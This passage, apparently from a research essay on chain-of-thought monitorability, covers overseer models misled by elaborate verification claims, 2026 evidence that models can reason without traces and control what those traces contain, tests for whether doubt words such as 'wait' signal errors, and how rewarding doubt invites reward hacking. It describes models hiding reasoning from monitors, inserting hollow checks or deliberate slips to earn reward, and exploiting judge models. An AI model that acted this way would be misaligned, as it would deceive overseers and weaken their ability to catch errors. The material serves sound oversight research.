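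| Overseer | Unlabelled reviews: no account → most elaborate | Labelled reviews: no account → most elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

With unlabelled reviews, the rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant in each review removed much of the problem, but the three models in the table still became more suspicious as the accounts grew. The Qwen model's confidence was not a useful sign of error, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

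Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to claims of verification rather than length, partly because the longest account did not produce the most rejections. But the longest account contained the most claims of verification, so this comparison can't separate the two. The accounts were also templates rather than real reasoning traces.

The finding that overseers still caught the errors may not carry over to a mathematics trace. The restaurant overseers could see evidence against a wrong recommendation, but someone reading a long derivation may have only their own calculation to compare it with. If they don't do that calculation, a false "I checked this" could be more persuasive. Chen and colleagues did not test hidden errors.

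### Monitoring in late 2026

Emmons and colleagues' favourable results date from October 2025, and more recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that the traces of its Astra model reveal less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

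*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) studies monitorability through two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Base models that were better at predicting text reasoned better without a trace, as did models with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

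These trends affect both reasons Korbak and colleagues give for monitoring. If models can solve more problems without a trace, fewer tasks require them to reveal their reasoning. Their tendency to write their reasoning down also becomes less reliable if they can control their traces better. A model that can keep a subject out of its trace can presumably also leave out "wait", though it might not do so.

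Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the same concern at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, so the interpretability team considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations.

### A sequence of tests

Before relying on doubt words, an overseer should measure hits and false alarms on the exact model version in use. Kou and colleagues recommend this because sensitivity and criterion can change during training. The sampling settings and kind of problem should also match actual use. With 200 pairs of correct and faulty prefixes and rates like those of OLMo-3, each rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. This test shows whether the words respond to planted errors. If the two rates are equal, the overseer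 should ignore the words.

Comparing several traces of the same problem extends the test to the model's own mistakes. If markers are more common in the wrong attempts, the difficulty of the problem can't be the explanation. Only problems with both right and wrong attempts are useful here, and their expected share is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance of a right answer and n is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, this is 57% for problems the model solves 90% of the time but only 8% for problems it solves 99% of the time. Testing a very accurate model therefore takes many more attempts or harder problems.

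The overseer should then find out whether revisions change answers. Du and colleagues' method works for this if the score is the chance of the right answer instead of the original one. Suppose this chance in the seating problem is 30% just before a "wait" that follows 398, and 90% after the check, so the check has added 60 points. For a "wait" that follows 408, the chance might be 95% both before and after the check, which has then added nothing. A fall would mean that the check had moved the model away from a right answer.

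This test can give a different result from the first. Model B's habitual checks may repair errors even though its markers are useless as a warning. Another model may write "wait" mainly after errors but seldom fix them, and an overseer could still use its markers to decide where to look.

A probe can show whether the activations contain a warning that is missing from the text. Boppana and colleagues' comparison of a probe with a text monitor is a useful model, although their probe predicted the final answer, not errors. The text monitor should be as strong as possible and see the question and the same part of the trace as the probe. If it does as well as the probe, the overseer may not need access to the activations. If the probe does better on traces of the same problem, it could catch some errors that have no marker in the text.

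False alarms don't necessarily make a monitor unusable either. Korbak and colleagues note that, when sampling takes little compute, a developer can sample another response if the monitor flags the first.

### Why rewarding doubt could make it useless

Even if doubt words help to reveal errors, rewarding a model for writing them does not train it to save them for errors. The model can get the reward by writing "let me check" after every step without changing its reasoning.

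Suppose such a reward led the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model to add a "wait" in 80% of the places where it would otherwise have written none. Its hit rate would rise from 74% to 95%, but its false-alarm rate would rise from 25% to 85%, so the likelihood ratio of a "wait" would fall from 2.9 to 1.1. If 5% of steps were wrong, seeing the word would raise the chance of an error to only 5.5%, compared with 13% without the reward.

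If visible corrections are rewarded instead, a model could earn the reward by making a slip and then repairing it. Rewarding only justified doubts would be better in principle, but someone would have to decide which doubts were justified. If a judge model did this, the model being trained could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Korbak and colleagues warn that training on the content of traces may make the traces less faithful to the model's decisions, though they also think it could lead models to reason more safely. Using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training can also put indirect pressure on traces, because developers may gradually favour models whose traces pass the monitor.

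The damage is not inevitable. OpenAI once scored traces by accident during reinforcement learning and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer writes that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. But OpenAI investigated monitorability in general, and doubt words may be more fragile than statements of intent because a model can easily add them almost anywhere.
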